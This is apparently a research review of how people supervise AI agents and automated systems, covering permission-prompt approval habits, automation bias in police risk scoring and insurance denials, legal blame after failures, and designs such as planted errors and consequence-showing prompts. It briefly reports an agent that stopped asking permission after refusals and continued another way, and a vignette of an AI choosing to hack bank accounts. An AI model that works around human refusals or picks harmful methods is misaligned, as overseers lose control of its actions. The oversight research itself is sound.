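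Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, but an employer who judged vigilance by counting interventions would have recorded a decline.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions these agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so a supervisor who checks the finished work can often still correct a mistake. These figures also rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed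 the work later.

### What developers say they do

Researchers can ask developers whether they read the prompts they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Survey respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle these requests.

| What respondents reported | Share |
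|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Taking more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Taking more care with unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Many developers seem to click quickly through familiar requests and slow down when one looks risky. This is a sensible way to catch requests that look dangerous, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, like the one to send an auditor a file called report.csv that secretly contained full invoices.

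Fewer than half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, and people may overstate how careful they are. On another question, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless some respondents count skimming as close attention.

Besides habit and time pressure, the interviewees blamed the number of prompts. One said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A developer could react in any of these ways without feeling less responsible for the result. The horror stories probably made errors seem more likely, much as a warning does.

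Refusing a request does not always give the developer control. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A log of that session would show that the supervisor was attentive, but not whether the refusals had any effect.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review was a factor in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. Closer attention would have helped little when the prompt did not explain what the command would do. The reports cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went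 wrong.

### Police officers and a risk score

Official decisions raise the same problem of interpretation. When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers questions in the VioGén system, which estimates the risk of another attack. The score determines how much protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks to a guard at her house. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, but they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*.

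*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) uses this figure to argue that officers are deferring to the system. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, did not have access to VioGén and took the figure from the 2014 study. In one passage, Eticas writes that 95 percent of officers left the score unchanged. That is different from 95 percent of scores being left unchanged, which could happen even if every officer changed one score in 20.

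As with coding agents, a high rate of agreement does not prove inattention. The officer also influences the score by how they answer the questions, and the 95 percent agreement rate does not capture that judgement. For example, if a frightened woman gives an uncertain answer about weapons, an officer who is worried for her might enter "yes" and then have no need to raise the score.

A better test would compare how often violence recurred among women whose low scores officers had kept and among those whose scores officers had raised. Researchers would have to account for the extra protection that a higher score brings, because it may prevent attacks that would have shown the officer was right to raise the score.

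Blame dilution is plausible here because an officer who keeps the score can point to an official system, but may have to defend a personal decision to raise it. Eticas notes that it is unclear who is responsible for the resulting level of protection. But it also cites research suggesting that officers question the system less when their workload increases, so lack of time may explain some of their agreement with it, even among officers who feel fully responsible.

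Accepting a wrong score can be fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home. Her husband later killed her. Like the car crashes, this case came to public attention because of its outcome. We can't tell from the police's acceptance of the score whether anyone considered raising it.

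The officer's formal role also affects what checks the law requires. Eticas points to a 2015 Spanish law that provides for oversight, including audits, of decisions that public bodies fully automate. The law does not cover systems in which a person takes part. Eticas argues that a system should also have independent audits if officers nearly always leave its scores unchanged. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a supervisor who rarely changes the result can still remove a legal safeguard.

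The 2014 study is now more than a decade old, so officers may use VioGén differently today.

### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

The time a person spends on each decision can reveal much more than how often they agree with a machine. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors reviewing claims for the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. A program called PxDx had already checked the tests and procedures on each claim against those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on denials where they did not match.

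At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 claims. Few claims could have received much more time than the average, because spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred would have left no time for the other 99. Nobody can read a patient's file in about a second, so this is strong evidence of nominal sign-off. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that reviewers signed the denials in batches.

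Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Patients sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge ruled on whether the patients had a case to argue, not on how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims.

The timings show that the doctors did not examine most of the claims, but are poor evidence that blame dilution was the reason. Cigna's process let doctors sign denials without opening a patient's file. Even a doctor who felt fully responsible for every patient could not have examined the claims at that pace, and would have had to work far more slowly or refuse to sign.

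## Who is blamed after a failure

When a supervisor misses an AI system's mistake and the mistake harms someone, people can blame the supervisor, the company that built the system or the employer that chose it. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, a jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. In experiments, people seldom blame a doctor less because an AI was involved, and sometimes blame the doctor more.

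### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators can shield a machine from blame, much as the front of a car shields the people inside by crumpling in a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over the system, and the technology appears faultless.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. It hit the water a little over four minutes after the sensors froze.

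The plane's design made recovery harder. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators listed several causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

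The pilots did have some control, because the plane was still recoverable more than a minute after the trouble began. Elish argues, however, that years of automated flying had given the two junior pilots little practice at handling such an emergency. Her cases can't show how often operators take the blame, because she picked the accidents to illustrate her idea and studied public perceptions more than court rulings.

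Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press and the patients' lawyers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. By that reasoning, supervisors of AI agents are likely to be blamed, because their job is to notice errors and after an accident it will usually look as if they could have.

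### The driver and the carmaker

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a man driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at roughly 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

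In August 2025, a federal jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main arguments against the company were that it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and had done too little to make sure they paid attention. The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio exposed a similar weakness in Ford's driver monitoring.

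The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33 percent share came to about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reports that he had also admitted he was wrong to be distracted by his phone, and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

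Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending.

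Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But the driver's share of responsibility does not determine whether Tesla deserves punishment, since a company can cause a third of the harm and still have acted recklessly.

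The verdict only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The driver took most of the blame, but he could have left the phone on the floor, and the jury did not treat the technology as faultless. The case is also unusual because the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School's article, most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. If fault were divided the same way in such a crash, the driver's family would receive nothing from Tesla in most American states, because the driver bore most of it. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that most lawsuits over Tesla's driving systems never reach trial.

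### The safety driver and Uber

The law treated the people involved very differently after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down just before the crash. Elish, who wrote before the criminal case ended, reports that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

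Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

Uber's human supervisor could have prevented the death by watching the road, so her conviction is not obviously unfair. The blame was still uneven, because nobody was charged for turning off the automatic braking and leaving one person's attention as the main safeguard. Uber settled with relatives of the victim, but only the supervisor was convicted. Some of the contrast with Tesla comes from the type of case, since a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, while prosecutors choose whom to charge and must prove a crime.

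### Mock jurors and radiologists

Few cases like these reach a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

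AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided with the patient after a radiologist made a mistake. The mistake was the same in every version of the scenario, and only the information about the AI changed. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
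|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was not blamed significantly less when an AI made the same mistake, but was blamed much more when the AI found the abnormality the radiologist had missed. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and expect it to be right, which would explain why information about its errors made them more lenient.

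That leniency is a little odd, because a warning that is correct half the time is a strong reason to look again. Alerts in the German screening programme were correct far less often, and second looks still found many cancers.

A 2026 follow-up, the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain bleed case again, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75 percent) found against the radiologist. That fell to 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The second figure is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so jurors evidently considered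 how the radiologist had reached the decision as well as its outcome.

Doctors face a similar choice about whether to follow an AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 2,808 people about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

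| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

US adults rated a doctor about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose, whatever the dose was. German physicians, whose colleagues advise the courts in malpractice cases there, rated an unusual dose significantly higher if the AI had recommended it, but German adults did not. The differences are modest, and every average rating is above the scale's midpoint.

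These results differ slightly from Bernstein's, in which agreeing with an AI gave the radiologist no significant protection compared with using no AI. But Tacconelli and colleagues had no version without an AI, so they couldn't make that comparison. Both studies show that agreeing with an AI looks better than overruling it.

### Nurses, physicians and the users of agents

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports experiments in which 780 people read about an AI system that misjudged how urgently a hospital patient needed care. The patient died. Participants blamed the nurse who operated the system about equally whether it needed her approval (in the loop) or she could only intervene (on the loop), even though a nurse on the loop gets no prompt and has to notice the error herself. They blamed her far less if she had no control once the system was running.

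The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had kept the system under human control. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations that people would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, participants did not blame the nurse any less, which supports half of Elish's argument. But they blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, so the nurse did not shield the people above her from blame.

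Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany about a physician who examined a scan for a tumour with advice from either an AI or a colleague. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6. The physician scored 5.2 with an AI and 5.0 with a colleague. The AI scored 1.8 and the colleague 3.5. Participants held hospital managers more responsible when the advice came from an AI, and they held the AI's developers more responsible than the colleague's instructors.

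Krügel and colleagues add up the responsibility scores of all the humans and find a lower total with an AI, which they call a responsibility gap. For wrong diagnoses, the total was 13.7 with an AI and 15.8 with a colleague. But replacing the colleague with an AI removes one human from the sum. The physician, the managers and the developers all received more responsibility with an AI, though not enough to offset the loss of the colleague's score.

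The physician's score was also about the same whether they had followed wrong advice from the AI or overruled correct advice. That conflicts with the mock-jury results, where overruling a correct AI was much more damaging. The physician's average score was above 5 out of 6, so the scale may have left too little room for a difference to appear.

People can be much more forgiving when an agent chooses its own methods. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame.

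| Who decided what | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of how much each had caused the loss followed the same pattern. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had acted the same way. Participants also judged the user less harshly when they read about a careless developer as well.

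These users had asked for something harmless, and nobody had appointed them to watch the AI. The nurse and the physician had a duty to oversee the system's work, which may be why they got so little leniency, though no experiment here tests this directly. A developer who asks a coding agent for a result resembles the user who asked for money, but once she has to approve each command, she also resembles the nurse. A permission prompt could therefore shift blame onto her even if it rarely helps her catch an error.

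### Why supervisors and onlookers can disagree

Human supervisors could feel less responsible for an AI agent's failure while others blame them as much as before. People reported feeling less responsible when an AI left them only one option, and less in control when a virtual partner shared their task. But jurors and survey respondents blamed doctors at least as much when an AI took part as when none did.

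Some of this mismatch arises because the studies made different comparisons. The virtual partner made people feel less in control than when they worked alone, while the German survey compared an AI with a colleague. The lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues made the same comparison as the survey, and participants also took more responsibility when the partner was an AI. However, they judged other people more harshly than themselves with either partner.

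Onlookers also know the outcome when they assign blame. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who said that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. An AI's mark on the scan permanently shows where the abnormality is. The jury also sees only that scan, whereas the radiologist judged it as one of many, most of them normal. Supervisors and jurors could therefore disagree about blame even if working with an AI had no effect on how responsible anyone felt.

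### Whether the prospect of blame improves checking

None of these studies tests whether supervisors check more because they expect blame. In the flight simulations, students checked more when they had to answer for their accuracy, but they expected to be questioned soon afterwards. Accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots.

The cost-benefit account suggests that blame has to be severe to matter when errors are rare. Suppose an agent errs once in 2,000 commands, a check finds half of its errors, and each check costs a developer $5 of her time. If she cares only about blame, checking a command is worthwhile only if each missed error would cost her more than $20,000. If only one missed error in ten leads to blame, being blamed has to cost her more than $200,000. Even the threat of such severe blame doesn't help if she already believes she is checking properly, as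 many of the programmers who missed defects did.

Some supervisors already worry a great deal about blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. More fear might change which mistakes they make instead of making them more careful. A radiologist who is fairly sure an alert is false may order another scan anyway, because a jury would punish her for wrongly dismissing it.

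Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-jury experiments, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. This is plausible, but the experiments measured jurors' decisions, not radiologists' behaviour. Fear of overruling the AI can't have been decisive in the Swedish trial, where radiologists chose not to recall most of the women the AI rated most at risk.

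Defensive supervision would have mixed effects on safety. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever she or the AI flags a scan will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. A loan officer who thinks agreeing with the AI protects her from blame has less reason to read the file.

Blame also comes late. The verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash, and the Uber driver's guilty plea more than five years after the pedestrian's death. A driver reaching for his phone is probably not thinking about a jury. Companies decide on design and marketing more deliberately, so the threat of liability may influence them more. Autoblog reports that Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its marketing to avoid trouble with California regulators. This shows that a company can change how it describes a system to future drivers, although Tesla was not responding to the verdict.

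### Whether the blame is fair

The case against blaming supervisors is that they have too little control. Krügel and colleagues trace this view to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is unjust to hold people responsible for a learning machine they can't sufficiently predict or control. Elish adds that designers often ask operators to step into an emergency at the last moment, which people do badly, and then treat the result as human error.

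But a machine cannot compensate a victim or accept punishment, so a person or an organisation has to. Elish herself agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. Some philosophers also doubt that humans lack control as often as critics suggest. *In the loop, out of sync* cites Köhler and colleagues, who hold that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness already cover most cases. Krügel and colleagues discuss another proposal, that people can choose to answer for harm an AI has caused even when they are not strictly to blame for it.

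The reply is convincing in part, but it does not show that the person closest to the failure should answer for it. A hospital can explain a death and compensate the family without blaming the nurse. Whether she deserves blame should depend on whether a reasonably careful nurse in her position would have caught the error.

Hidden-error tests could help courts decide who is to blame. When Anthropic showed testers a dangerous command, 86 percent approved it. If a developer approved a similar command at work and lost her employer's data, she would have done what most testers did. The law can demand more care than most people take, but an employer who knows that reviewers catch so few dangerous commands and relies on their approval anyway should bear much of the blame.

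## Designs meant to keep supervisors responsible and attentive

An employer can try to improve supervision by making supervisors feel more responsible, getting them to think before they approve, directing their attention to the decisions that matter, or relying on them less. A few of these designs have helped people catch more errors in experiments. Others mainly change what people say about their responsibility, and some have not been tested on people who supervise AI agents.

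| Design | Evidence that supervisors catch more errors |
|---|---|
| One named owner for each decision | Untested with AI agents |
| A reason that someone will read | Accountability for accuracy helped students, but accountability did not help professional pilots |
| A real choice | Changes how responsible people say they feel, and can lower accuracy |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Higher catch rates in some experiments, none in others |
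| Questions that force reflection on a plan | No clear gain over asking nothing |
| Planted errors | Promising laboratory results, untested with AI agents |
| Prompts that show consequences | Fewer unsafe approvals than with ordinary prompts |
| Rules written in advance | Fewer unwanted actions blocked than with case-by-case approval |
| Monitoring of the driver's gaze | Detects looking away, but drivers can watch an obstacle and still hit it |
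| A classifier in place of the person | Caught far more planted commands than people did in its maker's own test |

### One owner who can refuse

When any one of five developers can approve an agent's requests, each may assume that another has read them, like the listeners in the seizure experiment. An employer can prevent this by assigning each request to one person.

Naming one person as responsible probably helps less when that person already works alone. The recruiters in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment worked alone, and telling them that they were responsible for the selection did not significantly increase their checking. Having a sole owner also means that no second person checks the work. Employers who want two people can have them decide independently, since Cymek found no loafing among second inspectors who could not see the first inspectors' marks.

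Ownership can become a formality that only settles whom to blame. To prevent this, Passi and Singh recommend that employers specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest its output. Employers should also give these people time and training, and treat oversight as part of their job instead of adding it to a full workload. Before adopting an agent, employers should secure the right to an independent review and access to the logs they would need after a failure. Passi and Singh also want the companies that build agents to help, for instance by letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it.

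Mitchell and colleagues add that a supervisor needs expertise in the task and should not benefit from granting approval. By that standard, a developer with a deadline is a poor choice to supervise her own agent, because every refusal delays her work. Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and having supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skills. These proposals are sensible, but neither publication tests whether they help supervisors catch more problems.

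An owner also needs a real choice. Faas and colleagues found that people felt less responsible for a drone crash when the AI had left them only one option. But people who have a choice can make good advice worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants who could adjust an algorithm's recommendation were more willing to use it and more confident in the result, but their predictions were less accurate. The quality inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment also overruled an accurate system too often. A choice is most useful when the supervisor has information the AI lacks, as radiologists did when they had the patient's clinical history.

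### A reason that someone will read

Students in flight simulations run by Skitka and colleagues showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy. An employer could create a similar expectation by requiring a written reason for each approval and having someone read it. The supervisor would then have to account for every approval, even though nearly all of them turn out well.

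If a developer answers a hundred approval prompts a day and spends a minute writing a reason for each, the reasons take an hour and forty minutes. It would be more practical to require a reason only when an action is hard to undo. A manager doesn't need to read every reason either. If the manager reads a random 5 percent, the chance that none of a developer's next hundred reasons gets read is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

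Supervisors required to give a reason for approving an action can type "looks fine" or have the agent write the reason. It is better to ask for a fact they can know only by looking, such as which folder a command will delete. A supervisor could still name the folder without noticing that it is the wrong one. The effect could also fade if the manager stops replying, because people soon learn whether anyone reads what they write.

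### Deciding before the AI answers

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In one common version, they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

The best-known test appears in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). Participants had to pick the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

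When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64 percent of answers if its suggestion appeared immediately, compared with 48 percent under the three forcing designs combined. The forcing designs raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 percent. But people without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

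Across all questions, people were about as accurate at picking the ingredient with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 percent without forcing to about 67 percent with it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that forcing made people rely less on correct advice.

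Forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is wrong about 21 percent of the time. If the AI errs only once in a hundred answers, forcing is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good answer. These figures come from rough averages in a single experiment, but they show why forcing suits dangerous decisions better than routine ones.

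Cognitive forcing may be least effective for the people who need help most. On a stricter measure, which required participants to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to replace, it significantly improved answers to the questions the AI got wrong, but only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested more directly whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and judged whether each was guilty. A supposed AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Across this experiment and a second, people judged less accurately when they saw a wrong assessment before making their own judgment.

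Public bodies often use the worse order, in which officials see the system's assessment before judging the case themselves. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials confirm or change its assessment without recording their own, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. If they recorded their own assessment first, the prison service could at least see how often the system changed their minds.

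Results from medicine are mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The blog post *ai as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025) describes a trial in which Koshy, Olson and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Average accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, not a significant difference. The AI scored 87 percent alone, so the trial offers little evidence about how clinicians handle wrong advice. When clinicians went first, the AI could see their diagnosis,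 and its final write-up matched that diagnosis completely 48 percent of the time. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion therefore has to withhold her diagnosis from the AI.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and a hurried supervisor may enter any answer just to reveal the AI's. Radiologists have another reason to read the scan properly first, because mock jurors were less likely to find against a radiologist who had read it before seeing the AI's result. The method suits agents less well, because a developer cannot decide what the code should be without doing much of the agent's work. She could still write down beforehand which folders the agent should never touch.

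### Questions about the AI's plan

A supervisor can approve an agent's plan with as little thought as she puts into approving a single command. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about a plan would help people notice mistakes in it.

In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

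People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" could therefore mislead a reader who wants to know whether the exercise is better than asking no questions.

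A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict this ranking. In the model, people who looked for assumptions were significantly less accurate than people who got no questions. The model also shows higher accuracy on tasks with errors, although the raw results show the opposite. The analysis may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, which would explain both discrepancies. If so, the model would support the assumptions exercise, but the experiment cannot settle whether the exercise works until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this.

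Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but those who answered them missed the most errors. An employer who chose between the two exercises based on staff preference might therefore pick the worse one. Either exercise could also become routine, especially if people learn to click through multiple-choice answers.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so a plan may be a better point at which to ask for their attention. However, rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error in it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. An agent can depart from a good plan, so someone has to check separately whether it followed the plan.

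### Planted errors

Many airports add pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags, a practice called threat image projection. The screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through, then learns whether there was a planted image. This makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback, and lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

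Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images, but this does not show how much planting helps, because there is no comparison with screeners who never see planted images. The best evidence of an effect comes from the laboratory, where Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting targets when they became rare again. People became more willing to report targets but no better at telling them from harmless objects, so an employer should expect more false alarms too.

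Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About 34 percent looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65 percent for loose items in trays but only 8 percent for bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their catch rate for the realistic ones would be (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82 percent. The airport's overall catch rate of 88 percent may therefore be somewhat too high, but unrealistic images cannot account for most of it.

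Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. This would also make each check worth more to the supervisor. Suppose that only one real command in 2,000 is harmful, but the employer plants an error in one prompt in 50. If a check finds half of the planted errors, and the supervisor would pay $600 to avoid the retraining that follows a miss, each check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $600 = $6 to her. That exceeds the $5 cost of checking, even if she feels no responsibility for real damage.

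The employer would have to prevent planted commands from running if a supervisor approves them, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers. Measuring one person's catch rate also takes many planted errors. If a supervisor catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent. The method can also become less useful as people learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those.

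### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that gives supervisors the information ordinary prompts leave out. It quotes the user's original restriction, identifies the exact action about to happen, states the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and links this statement to the events behind it. In one example, an auditor should receive only totals, and the prompt states that the attachment contains data from the full invoices. The supervisor still has to compare this effect with the restriction, because the prompt does not call it a violation.

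Their experiment, published in November 2026, gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
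| Same facts arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information to show the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 more points, but the interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. People also decided about five seconds faster than with the full log. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the two designs.

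This is some of the clearest evidence that a design can raise the catch rate for an agent's actions, although half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. The extra time would matter more in real use. If one request in 200 were unsafe and people improved as much as they did in the experiment, the consequence prompt would take 56 minutes more than the short prompt per 200 requests and stop about 0.31 more unsafe actions. That is roughly three hours of work for each unsafe action stopped, which is reasonable to prevent a $10,000 loss but not a misplaced file.

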